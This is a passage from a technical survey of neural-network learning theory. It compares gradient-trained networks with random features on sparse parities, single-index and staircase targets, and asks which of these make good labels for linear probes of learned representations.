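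The network needs a width of about k·2^k, up to a logarithmic factor, which does not depend on d. The first training step needs a batch of roughly d^k examples. Random features need a width of order d^k for the same label, so with training the d^k scaling applies to the number of examples instead of the number of neurons.

The theorem covers only sign weights, even k and large batches. Extending it to Gaussian weights requires a lower bound on the Fourier gaps of functions less symmetric than majority. Barak and colleagues did not prove this bound, but they measured the gaps numerically and found them within a small constant factor of majority's.

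### Why the loss stays flat

The relevant weights can grow for a long time before the network predicts any better than chance. Barak and colleagues show this in a simplified network that multiplies k linear functions, each applied to its own block of bits, with one relevant bit per block. All weights start at 1. In the limit of small steps and exact gradients, the irrelevant weights do not change, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k−1 relevant weights.

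For k = 4, that rate is v³, so 1/v² falls linearly from 1 to 0. If each block has 100 bits, v has to reach 5 before the network's accuracy passes 51%, because noise from the 99 irrelevant bits in each block hides a smaller signal. By then 1/v² is 0.04, so 96% of the total training time has passed. The network goes from near-chance to near-perfect accuracy in the remaining 4%.

The same pattern appeared in real training runs. The loss stayed flat, then dropped suddenly, while the largest change in any weight since the start rose steadily throughout. This measure also distinguished a network that was going to learn the parity from one trained on random labels.

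### Experiments

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of 2, 3 and 4 bits out of 10, 20 and 30, with fresh examples at every step. They used fifteen architecture settings, including two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons and single neurons with a zigzag or sine activation. They combined these with three loss functions, three kinds of initial weights, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024.

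For every combination, with at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew like d^(αk), where the constant α depended on the architecture. Transformers and two-layer networks with just k neurons also learned the parities, but only with batches of at least 16.

The ReLU networks with 10 neurons had about 320 weights when d was 30. The counting bound caps their tangent features' average R-squared on four-bit parities at about 0.01, so lazy training is very unlikely to explain their success.

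A natural alternative explanation is that training wanders at random until it happens on the right bits. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject it:

- A random search is most likely to succeed on its first try, but in a million runs none succeeded near the start.
- Repeated runs from the same initial weights took similar times, even with different training examples.
- Wider networks would give a random search more chances, but the training time stopped improving beyond a certain width.

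The experiments covered only small problems, and the exponent in the number of steps got worse at larger d. With a success rate of 20% at the best learning rate, many individual runs may have failed.

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained ReLU networks with 512 neurons on a sparse parity, using gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. The networks abruptly began to learn when the number of training examples reached a critical value. Neurons that happened to be better aligned with the label then received larger updates. As they reduced the remaining error, the signal for the other neurons weakened until weight decay outweighed it, so only a few neurons specialised. A theory in which each neuron responds to the average of the others predicted when learning would start, but it underestimated how much the network improved afterwards.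 Adding an adjustable weight scale for each input bit to the theory fixed this.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) derives lower bounds on the effective width a network needs at initialisation to learn a sparse parity. Effective width does not count neurons with nearly identical activations separately. The bounds are close to tight for parities.

### The d^k limit

The statistical-query model from the counting section also limits training. A query with tolerance τ can detect at most 1/τ² parities, so finding one among all k-bit parities takes T queries with

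T/τ² ≥ constant × d^k

*On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions…* (2024) notes that gradient computations are a special case of statistical queries. Each entry of the gradient is the average of some function of the input and label. Estimating it from a batch of B examples gives an error of about 1/√B, so 1/τ² is about B. Each step on a two-layer network of fixed width makes one query per weight, so the number of queries is proportional to d. The total number of examples over all steps therefore has to be about d^(k−1).

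*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises results that agree with this estimate. Kou and colleagues proved in 2024 that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns the parity with batches of about d^(k−1) examples and a number of steps proportional to log d. Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that ordinary fully connected networks of bounded size need about d^(k−1) steps when each step uses a fresh example. Larger networks can often learn the parity from fewer examples.

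The limit is computational, because far fewer examples contain enough information to identify the parity. There are 3.9 million four-bit parities on 100 bits, so 22 yes-or-no labels are enough in principle to single one out, while gradient training needs about a million examples. Gaussian elimination needs little more than 100. When some labels are flipped at random, the problem gets much harder for every known method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, which learns noisy parities in subexponential time, far slower than Gaussian elimination on clean labels.

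The limit is not quite a theorem about training, because the statistical-query model allows the worst possible error within the tolerance, while sampling errors are random. Barzilai calls the link to stochastic gradient descent heuristic and points to cases where it fails. Specially designed networks can simulate Gaussian elimination if their gradients are precise enough. For standard networks trained in the usual way, however, the experiments are consistent with the estimate.

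### The window of useful targets

A parity is a good target when it has too many bits for random features but few enough for training. For 100 uniform bits, the two costs are roughly:

| k | Width of a fixed feature map for an average R-squared of 0.9, at least | Examples for gradient training, about d^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,455 | 100 |
| 3 | 145,530 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 3.5 million | 1 million |
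| 5 | 68 million | 100 million |
| 6 | 1.1 billion | 10 billion |
| 8 | 170 billion | 100 trillion |

The last column leaves out constant factors, which can be large. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the window starts at k = 3, or at k = 4 if the experimenter also wants to rule out lazy training. It ends at about k = 5 or 6, depending on how many examples the experimenter can use. The upper end falls as the number of input bits grows. At d = 10,000, a four-bit parity needs about a trillion examples.

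Both ends of the window assume uniform inputs. Non-uniform inputs can make a parity easier for random features to represent, as the previous section showed, but they can also make the relevant bits much easier for gradient training to find. Several proofs that training beats fixed features rely on the bits being easier to find.

### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses parities of k bits, where k is odd. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, so the parity equals their shared value. Over all inputs, each relevant bit has a correlation of ½ with the label, and every other bit has none. The first gradient step therefore turns some neurons into functions of the sum of the relevant bits.

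A fixed feature map still has to fit the parity on the uniform half. Suppose that the map has N features with values between −1 and 1, that the readout weights have length at most B, and that k is at most d/16. Then for some choice of the k bits, the hinge loss is at least

½ − √N·B / (√2·2^k)

Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1, and getting only the revealing half right lowers it to ½. Reducing the loss much further requires a number of features or a weight length that is exponential in k. But a readout that returns one relevant bit already has 75% accuracy, so a probe experiment with this design should report accuracy on the uniform half separately.

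The guarantee for training applies only when k is at most of order d^(1/10), the gradients are exact, and each neuron's output stops rising at 6. It is also very weak at practical sizes, because its error bound for a three-bit parity, ignoring constants, falls below 1 only when d exceeds about 8 × 10¹⁷.

### Does training need a head start?

In Daniely and Malach's example, fixed features do noticeably better than guessing, so training could be amplifying that advantage. Malach and colleagues asked whether gradient descent can succeed when the tangent model has almost no advantage over predicting 0.

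In a small fraction α of the training inputs, each bit is +1 with probability ¾, and the remaining inputs are uniform. On the biased inputs, the average product of a bit with the label is (½)^(k−1) for a relevant bit and a quarter of that for an irrelevant one. The model starts as a linear function and becomes the product of the bits with large weights, and one gradient step is enough to reach zero error. However, any map with p fixed features has an R-squared of at most about α + p/N on some k-bit parity, where N is the number of k-bit parities.

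They tested this by training an ordinary two-layer network of 128 ReLU neurons on the parity of 7 bits out of 128. Training succeeded when α was above zero, while the best tangent model did little better than predicting 0. With uniform inputs, the d^(k−1) estimate for this parity is about 4 trillion examples, so a small share of biased inputs can extend the window considerably.

If a network starts by outputting 0 everywhere and gradient descent reliably improves on that, its tangent model must also do better than predicting 0, though its advantage can be tiny. The network and its tangent model have the same gradient at the start, and if that gradient were smaller than the error in estimating it, training might never make progress. Malach and colleagues prove that under these conditions the tangent model lowers the squared loss by at least τ²/(2C²), where τ is the error in the gradient and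 C bounds the size of the network's outputs and gradients.

A network that starts with nonzero outputs can learn without this advantage. In a second construction, a fraction α of the inputs are a fixed pattern, with +1 on the relevant bits and −1 on all the others, and their labels are coin flips. For every polynomial-size feature map chosen without knowing the input distribution, there is such a parity on which the feature map's advantage over predicting 0 is exponentially small in d. But a network that initially outputs −1 on every input has errors that are never negative, so its first gradient depends on the average value of each bit, which is α for relevant bits and −α for the others. One step finds the relevant bits, and the final loss is at most α. The network was built for this purpose, but it shows that training can use information in the inputs that fixed features cannot.

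### Learning under every input distribution

All these results depend on a particular input distribution. In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) asked whether this dependence is unavoidable. If an ordinary network can learn a class of functions under every input distribution, can a linear model on fixed features learn it too? They also asked whether a class that statistical-query algorithms can learn under every input distribution must have low dimension complexity.

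Patel answered no to the statistical-query question in September 2026, and Barzilai answered no to the question about networks in October. Both used the same class of functions. The input has m³ bits, split into m blocks of m² bits. Each block has one conjunction, a condition such as "x₁ is true and x₂ is false", and the label is true if at least one conjunction holds. The dimension complexity of this class is at least exponential in m. Patel's algorithm learns it under any input distribution with a number of queries exponential in only about m^(2/3), and Barzilai proves a similar bound for the training time of a two-layer ReLU network.

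Barzilai's network has a separate group of neurons for each block, and each neuron receives every bit and its negation. The first training step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Random noise added to the biases leaves some neurons active on only a few examples, all with a true label. For each of these neurons, the step adds 1 to the weight of every bit or negation that is true in at least one of those examples.

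Suppose the conjunction is "x₁ is true and x₂ is false", and a neuron is active on the examples (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The only statements that fail in both examples are "x₁ is false" and "x₂ is true". After the step, the neuron's activation drops by 1 for each of these two statements that holds for a new input, so the neuron counts violations of the conjunction. Ordinary gradient descent on the readout then combines many such neurons to produce the label.

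Ignoring constants, the advantage appears only when m is above about 24 million, which means about 10²² input bits. At that size, Barzilai's bound on the training time drops below the exponential lower bound. It is still unknown whether ordinary gradient descent without added noise can achieve the same.

The result also has little bearing on probes, because dimension complexity requires a readout with no errors. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) proves a result that allows errors. If mini-batch gradient descent can learn a model without any assumptions about the data distribution, then with high probability a polynomial number of random features can approximate the target. That number depends on the number of training steps and the numerical precision, so it can still exceed the width of a practical network. But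 when errors are allowed, any super-polynomial advantage of this kind of training over random features has to come from particular input distributions.

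## Single-index and staircase functions under training

Training can have a very large advantage over random features only on particular input distributions, so theorists measure the advantage on simple distributions. For Gaussian inputs they mostly use single-index functions, and for uniform bits they use staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, in which each term adds one new bit. In both families, the target's highest degree determines how many examples a fixed kernel needs, but gradient training can need far fewer if the target also has low-degree terms.

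### The information exponent

The information exponent of a single-index label g(z) plus noise, with z = w·x, is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the link function g has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. It is 1 for g(z) = z³, because z³ is correlated with z, and 3 for g(z) = z³ − 3z, which is the third Hermite polynomial h₃ up to scale.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) introduced the exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* to predict how long gradient descent takes to find w. They train a single neuron, using one fresh example per step. The neuron already has the right link function g, so only its unit-length weight vector v has to be learned. The average loss is a constant minus a sum of terms proportional to powers of m, the cosine between v and w, with one power for each degree present in g. A random start has m ≈ 1/√d.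 Near zero the lowest power, m^k, dominates, so m grows at a rate proportional to m^(k−1).

This gives the same long plateau as for sparse parities. For k = 3 and 10,000 inputs, the cosine takes 98 units of time to reach 0.5 and only one more to reach 1.

Sampling noise makes the search longer still, because it limits the step size:

1. Over T steps of size s, the noise moves m by about s√T. To keep this below the starting value 1/√d, s can be at most 1/√(Td).
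2. The signal has to move m by about its own starting size, so T·s·m^(k−1) must be at least m. With m = 1/√d, this means that T·s is at least d^((k−2)/2).
3. Combining the two conditions gives T ≥ d^(k−1).

Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this threshold is correct up to logarithmic factors for k ≥ 3. The number of examples needed is about d for k = 1 and d·log d for k = 2. They assume Gaussian inputs and a link function whose slope grows no faster than a polynomial.

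### Finding the direction, then fitting the curve

Once the cosine reaches any fixed positive value, the neuron needs only about d more examples to align with w, whatever the exponent. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and the target z³ − 3z, runs from random starts used most of 90 million examples searching for this initial alignment, while runs that started at a cosine of 0.5 converged within 1.5 million.

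A learner that does not know g must also fit it, but g is a function of one variable. A polynomial of degree 10 in z has 11 coefficients, while a general polynomial of degree 4 in 100 inputs has 4.6 million. If g has high-degree parts, the learned direction must be accurate. When its cosine with w is m, the best curve explains a share m^(2k) of the variance at degree k. A cosine of 0.9 explains 81% of the variance of a linear target but only 43% for a degree-4 target, and a cosine of 0.99 explains 98% and 92%.

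*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) describes what a single large gradient step does to a whole layer when the target has information exponent 1 and the width and number of examples are both proportional to d. After the step, the layer's kernel is approximately the original random-feature kernel applied to inputs stretched along w, by an amount that grows with the square of the step size. Training therefore has much the same effect as giving the relevant direction a higher variance in the data, which was one of the ways to make a hard function easy for random features.

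### The generative exponent

The gradient of the squared loss on a fresh example depends on the label only through its product with a function of the input. Methods limited to such products need at least about d^(k/2) examples, where k is the information exponent, and gradient descent on a smoothed loss achieves this rate. A learner that transforms the labels can succeed with fewer examples.

If y = z³ − 3z without noise, the label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, because z³ − 3z − 2 = (z − 2)(z + 1)². By symmetry, the label is below −2 exactly when z is below −2. We can replace each label with +1 if it is above 2, −1 if it is below −2, and 0 otherwise. The new label has an average product of 0.108 with z, so its information exponent is 1. Averaging the inputs, each multiplied by its new label, gives 0.108w plus noise. The signal becomes as large as the noise with about four examples per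 input dimension, or 12,000 examples for 3,000 dimensions.

In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) define the generative exponent as the lowest k for which the average of h_k(z) among examples with the same label is not always zero. They prove that it equals the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. The generative exponent is 2 for even polynomial link functions and 1 for all other polynomials. An even function gives z and −z the same label, so no transformation of the label can create a linear part.

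Their example of a harder function is y = z²e^(−z²). The label 0.303, for instance, arises when z² is either 0.50 or 1.76. Given this label, the two values have probabilities of about 60% and 40% under the Gaussian distribution, so the average of z² is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 1.76 ≈ 1, which is also its average when the label is unknown. The average is exactly 1 for every label, so no transformation of the label produces a quadratic part either, and the generative exponent is 4.

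Damian and colleagues prove that statistical-query algorithms with polynomially many queries need about d^(k/2) examples when the generative exponent k is at least 2. They give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate. Without limits on computing time, about d examples are enough. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the rates for some common link functions are:

| Link function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Fixed kernel | Gradient descent on fresh examples | Best known efficient method |
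|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 1 | 1 | d^k for the part up to degree k | d | d |
| z² | 2 | 2 | d² | d | d |
| z³ | 1 | 1 | d³ | d | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d³ | d² | d |
| h₄(z) | 4 | 2 | d⁴ | d³ | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d^k for the part up to degree k | d³ | d² |

The kernel column follows from the degree barrier. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a kernel trained on any polynomial number of examples still has some error on a function of infinite degree, such as a ReLU neuron. A single trained neuron learns such a function from about d log d examples.

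### Closing the gap with neural networks

If training uses each example more than once, a network can transform the labels without a separate preprocessing step. The first step on an example changes the network's output on it by an amount that depends on the label, so the next gradient on the same example contains products such as y². Work from 2024 showed that this is enough to learn polynomial link functions from about d examples.

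For generative exponents k of 3 or more, the best guarantee for a trained network had been about d^(k−1) examples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lowered this to d^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors, for every generative exponent. The method trains a two-layer network with gradients but also perturbs the weights to smooth the loss, so it is not the standard procedure. In experiments on z²e^(−z²), the number of examples needed grew roughly like d², as predicted. If w has only s nonzero entries, with s much smaller than √d, a variant needs about s^k examples. With ten nonzero entries among 10,000 and k = 4, that is on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

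For generative exponents of 1 and 2, trained networks match the information-theoretic limit up to logarithmic factors. For higher exponents, the statistical-query bound indicates that the gap to this limit is computational. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* adds that when the link function is even and the labels are very noisy, large gaps can appear even where the generative exponent looks favourable.

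The exponents also do not reflect how large the coefficients are. The wave cos(10z) has an information exponent of 2, but its degree-2 coefficient is about 10⁻²⁰, and the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the coefficient. Damian and colleagues cite a proof, based on a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the direction in a certain noisy single-index problem, however many examples it has. Without noise, some algorithms can use the periodicity of a link function to find the direction quickly, but they are not statistical-query algorithms and are very different from gradient training.

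### Staircase functions

In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) compare two functions of three unknown bits among d uniform bits, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both have degree 3, and any method with fixed features needs on the order of d³ features and d³ examples to learn either.

The difference shows up in the first gradient steps. Consider a neuron with a smooth activation, small weights, and an output weight and derivatives that all equal 1, and ignore the sampling noise. While the network's output is still small, the relevant weights grow as follows:

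| Target | Growth rate of w₁ | Growth rate of w₂ | Growth rate of w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | w₂w₃ | w₁w₃ | w₁w₂ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | w₁ | w₁w₂ |

In the staircase, the term x₁ makes w₁ grow immediately. Then x₁x₂ makes w₂ grow, and w₁ and w₂ together make w₃ grow. If the weights start at zero, they grow like t, t²/2 and t⁴/8, so w₃ reaches 1 at t ≈ 1.7. For the isolated parity, weights that start at zero stay there. If they start at 0.01, which is typical for 10,000 inputs, they take 99 units of time to reach 1.

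A function has the merged-staircase property if its parities can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new bit. Abbe and colleagues prove that wide two-layer networks, in a scaling where the weights move substantially, cannot learn a function of a fixed number of bits from order d examples if it lacks this property. They can learn functions that have it for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions are symmetric functions such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this function unchanged, so the weights on x₁ and x₂ stay equal, as do those on x₃ and x₄. The network therefore gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although only x₁x₃ appears in the function.

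### Leap complexity

*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) extends the idea to functions whose terms can add several bits at once. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The leap of x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ is 2, and the leap of an isolated k-bit parity is k. For Gaussian inputs, each new variable counts as many times as its degree in the term, so h_k(z) has leap k, which is also its information exponent.

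They conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks learn a function of leap L in about d^(L−1) steps with one fresh example each, or about d if L is 1. The d^(k−1) conjecture for k-bit parities is a special case. They prove the rate for some polynomials of Gaussian inputs, training the layers one after the other and keeping the weights within bounds. For functions of six bits out of 100, leaving out constants, the conjecture gives:

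| Target | Leap | Examples for fixed features | Examples for gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | 1 billion | 100 |

In the first row, fixed features need fewer examples than training, but they also need about a billion features.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on inputs of d = 100 bits, with a target made of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The network learned the terms in that order, with long plateaus in between, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps. A 14-bit parity on its own would take about 10²⁶ steps under the conjecture, compared with about 10⁸ here.

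### Single-index targets learned in context

In all these examples the hidden direction is fixed, so training can store it in the weights. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) studies models that must find a new direction in every prompt. Each prompt contains L labeled example inputs, followed by a query input. The link function is the same in all prompts, and the model must predict the query's label without changing its weights.

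The comparison is between two models, each with one layer of linear attention. The kernel learner passes every input through a fixed set of polynomial features before the attention layer. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs, then applies a learned one-dimensional function to the result. Its attention layer can average the example inputs, each multiplied by its label, and project the query onto this average. If the link function has a linear part, the average points roughly along the hidden direction.

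Gu and colleagues prove that with unlimited pretraining, the kernel learner needs prompts of about d^k examples to recover the degree-k part of the target. The feature learner recovers all degrees together once L is of order d. In their main example there are 32 inputs, and 75% of the target's variance is linear and 25% quadratic. Their formulas then give these errors, as shares of the variance:

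| Examples per prompt | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In an experiment with only 24 different directions in pretraining and 1.2 million prompts of 1,024 examples each, the kernel learner had a slightly lower error than the feature learner on those directions (0.037 against 0.046) but a higher error on new directions (0.66 against 0.35). The feature learner's error can increase when test prompts are longer than training prompts, because its curve was fitted to the noisier projections of shorter prompts.

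The results require a link function with a linear part and concern complete sets of polynomial features rather than random ones. But a similar limit applies to random attention. In this linear model, a readout of H attention heads with random weights captures only about H/d² of the variance of the projection that the trained layer computes, where d is the number of inputs. With 12 heads and 32 inputs, that is about 1%.

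### Which of these targets make good probe labels

The symmetry argument gives upper limits on the expected R-squared for 100 inputs and a layer of 4,096 random neurons. The limits for functions of z assume inputs on a sphere, which are close to Gaussian in 100 dimensions. The last column leaves out constants.

| Label | R-squared from random features, at most | Examples for gradient training on that label |
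|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 0.92 | 100 |
| z² | 0.81 | 500 |
| z³ − 3z | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| h₄(z) | 0.01 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 0.62 | 100 |

A ReLU neuron and z³ are poor labels because they are mostly linear. The ReLU neuron is mostly linear despite its infinite degree, and z³ is 60% linear. The labels z³ − 3z, h₄(z) and x₁x₂x₃ are much better, because random features miss nearly all of their variance but training can still learn them. With Gaussian inputs, the limit on the fraction of variance that random features can capture rises to about 0.05 for z³ − 3z and h₄(z), because a random layer can also use the length of the input. The steep wave is a poor label because gradient training has almost no signal for finding its direction.

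A full staircase makes a poor probe label because the low-degree terms that help training also help a probe on random features. For example, x₁ alone predicts the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with 75% accuracy. It is better to train the network on the full staircase and probe only for x₁x₂x₃. Random features fit that term as badly as before, but the network now needs only about d examples to find the three bits. Under the conditions of the 2022 theorem, a readout of the trained first layer can fit any function of those bits, whether or not it appears in the training target.

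## Whether training has learned the function or only the inputs it depends on

Training could make a label decodable without forming a representation of it, contrary to premise (D). It may only concentrate a layer's weights on the few inputs the label depends on. The layer then acts as a set of random features on a small space, where random features can fit almost any function. Almost any function of those inputs therefore becomes decodable, including functions that played no part in training.

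### A network trained on one parity of four bits

Suppose a network with 100 uniform input bits has learned the parity x₁x₂x₃x₄, and its neurons now depend only on those four bits. Four bits have 16 patterns, so each neuron's activation is a list of 16 numbers, one per pattern. If 16 neurons have linearly independent lists, every function of the four bits is a weighted sum of their activations.

One such set is easy to write down. Let s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) be a pattern of signs, and consider the neuron

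max(0, s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + s₄x₄ − 3)

The sum of the four products is 4 when the bits match the pattern and at most 2 otherwise, so the neuron outputs 1 on its own pattern and 0 on the other 15. With one neuron per pattern, the readout weight on each neuron is the function's value on that neuron's pattern. The weights s₁s₂s₃s₄ give the trained parity, s₁s₂ gives x₁x₂, and s₁s₂s₃ gives x₁x₂x₃. Besides the trained parity, a probe can read 14 other non-constant parities: four single bits, six pairs and four triples.

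Gradient training can produce neurons with every pattern of signs on the relevant bits. In Barak and colleagues' account of how training finds those bits, the first step makes each neuron's weights on them proportional to its own random starting signs, up to a common sign. With four relevant bits, all 16 patterns are therefore equally likely, and it takes about 54 neurons, on average, to include every one. The neurons still depend slightly on the other bits. With 101 inputs and exact gradients, each irrelevant weight is 3/97 the size of a relevant one. If the relevant weights have size 1, the 97 irrelevant bits together add noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a sum whose possible values are 2 apart.

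When the label is x₁x₂x₃, a linear probe on a random layer of 4,096 neurons has an expected R-squared of at most 0.025, but one on the trained layer can predict the label perfectly. Premises (A), (B) and (C) all hold, yet the network was never trained to predict x₁x₂x₃, which is uncorrelated with its training label. A linear probe on the trained layer would fail on x₁x₂x₃x₅, because the neurons don't depend on x₅.

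### When the neurons are too much alike

A readout may be able to compute the trained parity from a layer without being able to compute every other parity of the same four bits. If every neuron has equal weights on the four bits, its activation depends on them only through their sum, which is enough to determine the trained parity. But the sum takes only five values and doesn't distinguish one pair of bits from another, so the closest a readout can get to x₁x₂ is the average of all six pairwise products.

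*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) describes another case. Its theorem concerns networks with the largest possible margin, meaning the largest gap between the outputs for the right and wrong class at a given weight size. For the parity of k bits and the activation zᵏ, every neuron with nonzero weights depends on exactly the k relevant bits, with weights of equal size. For four bits, each neuron is a multiple of

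(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + s₄x₄)⁴ = 40 + 32 × (the six pair products) + 24 × (the four-bit product)

where each product carries the matching signs. There are no single bits or triples in this expression. A network of such neurons can output exactly the parity only if it contains all eight sign patterns, counting a pattern and its opposite as one, because otherwise the pair products don't cancel. Those eight neurons span the constant, the six pairs and the trained parity, and nothing else.

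These are the R-squared values a linear probe could reach:

| Label | Untrained layer of 4,096, at most | Trained, varied neurons | Trained, equal weights | Trained, fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0.025 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.83 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₅ | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Like random ones, trained ReLU neurons without biases never support the triples.

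Real networks may fall between these columns. Göring and colleagues trained 512 ReLU neurons on a parity of four bits out of 35, and nine specialised. Even if those nine depended only on the four bits, the R-squared values of probes on them could total at most nine. The trained parity would account for one of that total, so the 14 relatives would average at most 0.57. The other neurons stayed near their starting weights, so they would help mainly with single bits and pairs.

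The activation function also affects how easily a probe can decode functions the network was not trained on. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. They also fitted classifiers for other ways of dividing the same clusters. During training, these other divisions became easier to decode in ReLU networks and harder in networks with tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation. The input weights of the tanh neurons all aligned with the axis that separates the classes, which erases differences within a class. A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from inputs on which it is inactive, so different neurons specialised in different clusters.

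The clusters in that experiment had random positions, so all the divisions were easy from the start. In an XOR version, the clusters sat at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. Neurons of both types learned to distinguish clusters within a class, because no single axis separates the classes. So a first hidden layer trained on a hard function may be especially likely to represent related functions too.

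Later layers can behave differently. Alleman and colleagues relate their work to neural collapse, in which long training makes the last layer's activations depend only on the label. If this collapse were complete in a network trained on x₁x₂x₃x₄, a probe on the last layer would have an R-squared of 1 for this parity and 0 for the other 14.

### What a gradient step records about the target

The gradient for a first-layer neuron is a weighted average of inputs, so it is a direction in input space. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2023) builds a general theory of two-layer networks on such directions. In its simplest case, training learns the directions by taking one gradient step on the inner weights, then learns the function by fitting only the readout. The final loss is close to that of the best readout of limited size on those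 weights.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, show how little of the target the step can record. Their inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a polynomial that depends on r directions out of d. Training goes as follows:

1. Subtract the best linear fit from the labels.
2. Take one large step on the inner weights, with weight decay that exactly cancels their starting values.
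3. Redraw the biases at random.
4. Fit the readout.

To leading order, the step replaces a neuron's weight vector w with a multiple of Hw, where H is the average of the target's matrix of second derivatives. H turns every vector into a combination of the r relevant directions. The resulting network is similar to a random feature model restricted to those directions, so it needs about r^p neurons instead of d^p to fit polynomials of degree p.

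The target enters only through H, so training on two targets with the same H produces nearly the same features. For example, h₂(z) and h₂(z) + h₄(z) have the same H because the second derivative of h₄ averages to zero. A network trained this way on h₂(z) alone should therefore support a probe for h₄(z) about as well as a network trained on the sum. The probe would recover h₄(z) even though the training labels never contained it and random features miss nearly all of its variance.

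The theorem applies only to functions whose quadratic part involves all r directions. A parity of four bits has no quadratic part, so that case needs the argument of Barak and colleagues.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study targets with a linear part, when the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow in proportion. The first step then moves all the neurons along nearly the same direction, which lines up with the target's linear part. What a readout can do afterwards depends on the step size:

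- After a small step, the trained features beat the random ones, but no ridge regression on them beats the best linear model of the raw inputs. The layer has partly found the direction, yet it can't support any nonlinear function of it.
- After a step large enough to change the weights by about their own size, the features can beat this linear limit. For a target and neurons that both use the S-shaped function erf, the error falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples.

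The large-step result holds only for some combinations of activation and target. For instance, neurons with an odd activation and no biases can't represent z², since every sum of odd functions is odd.

The stretched kernel that Lobo and colleagues derived for one large step suggests a more gradual change. To leading order, the amount of stretch depends on the target only through the size of its linear part. The step raises the eigenvalue of the linear function along the target direction and mixes a quadratic function of that direction into the top eigenfunction. The kernel keeps all the other directions, and its eigenvalues decay at the same rate as before. So after one step, a probe with limited examples should gain most on linear and quadratic functions of the learned direction, and less on high-degree functions of it.

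In a simulation with 300 inputs and the target 2z² + 3z + 4 sin(2z), Lobo and colleagues gave the stretched kernel the right direction but not the function of z. As the training set grew, the test error of a network with 400 neurons approached the kernel's. On this target, the trained network did roughly what a fixed kernel does once it is given the direction.

### Transfer to other functions of the same inputs

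If a layer has learned variables instead of one function, refitting only the readout should be enough to learn new functions of those variables. Damian and colleagues prove this for their setting. With 100 inputs, four relevant directions and polynomials of degree 4, and leaving out constants, the numbers of examples are roughly:

| Task | Examples |
|---|---|
| Any degree-4 target, with a fixed kernel | 100 million |
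| The original target, with one step on the inner weights | 66,000 |
| Another degree-4 polynomial of the same directions, refitting only the readout | 256 |

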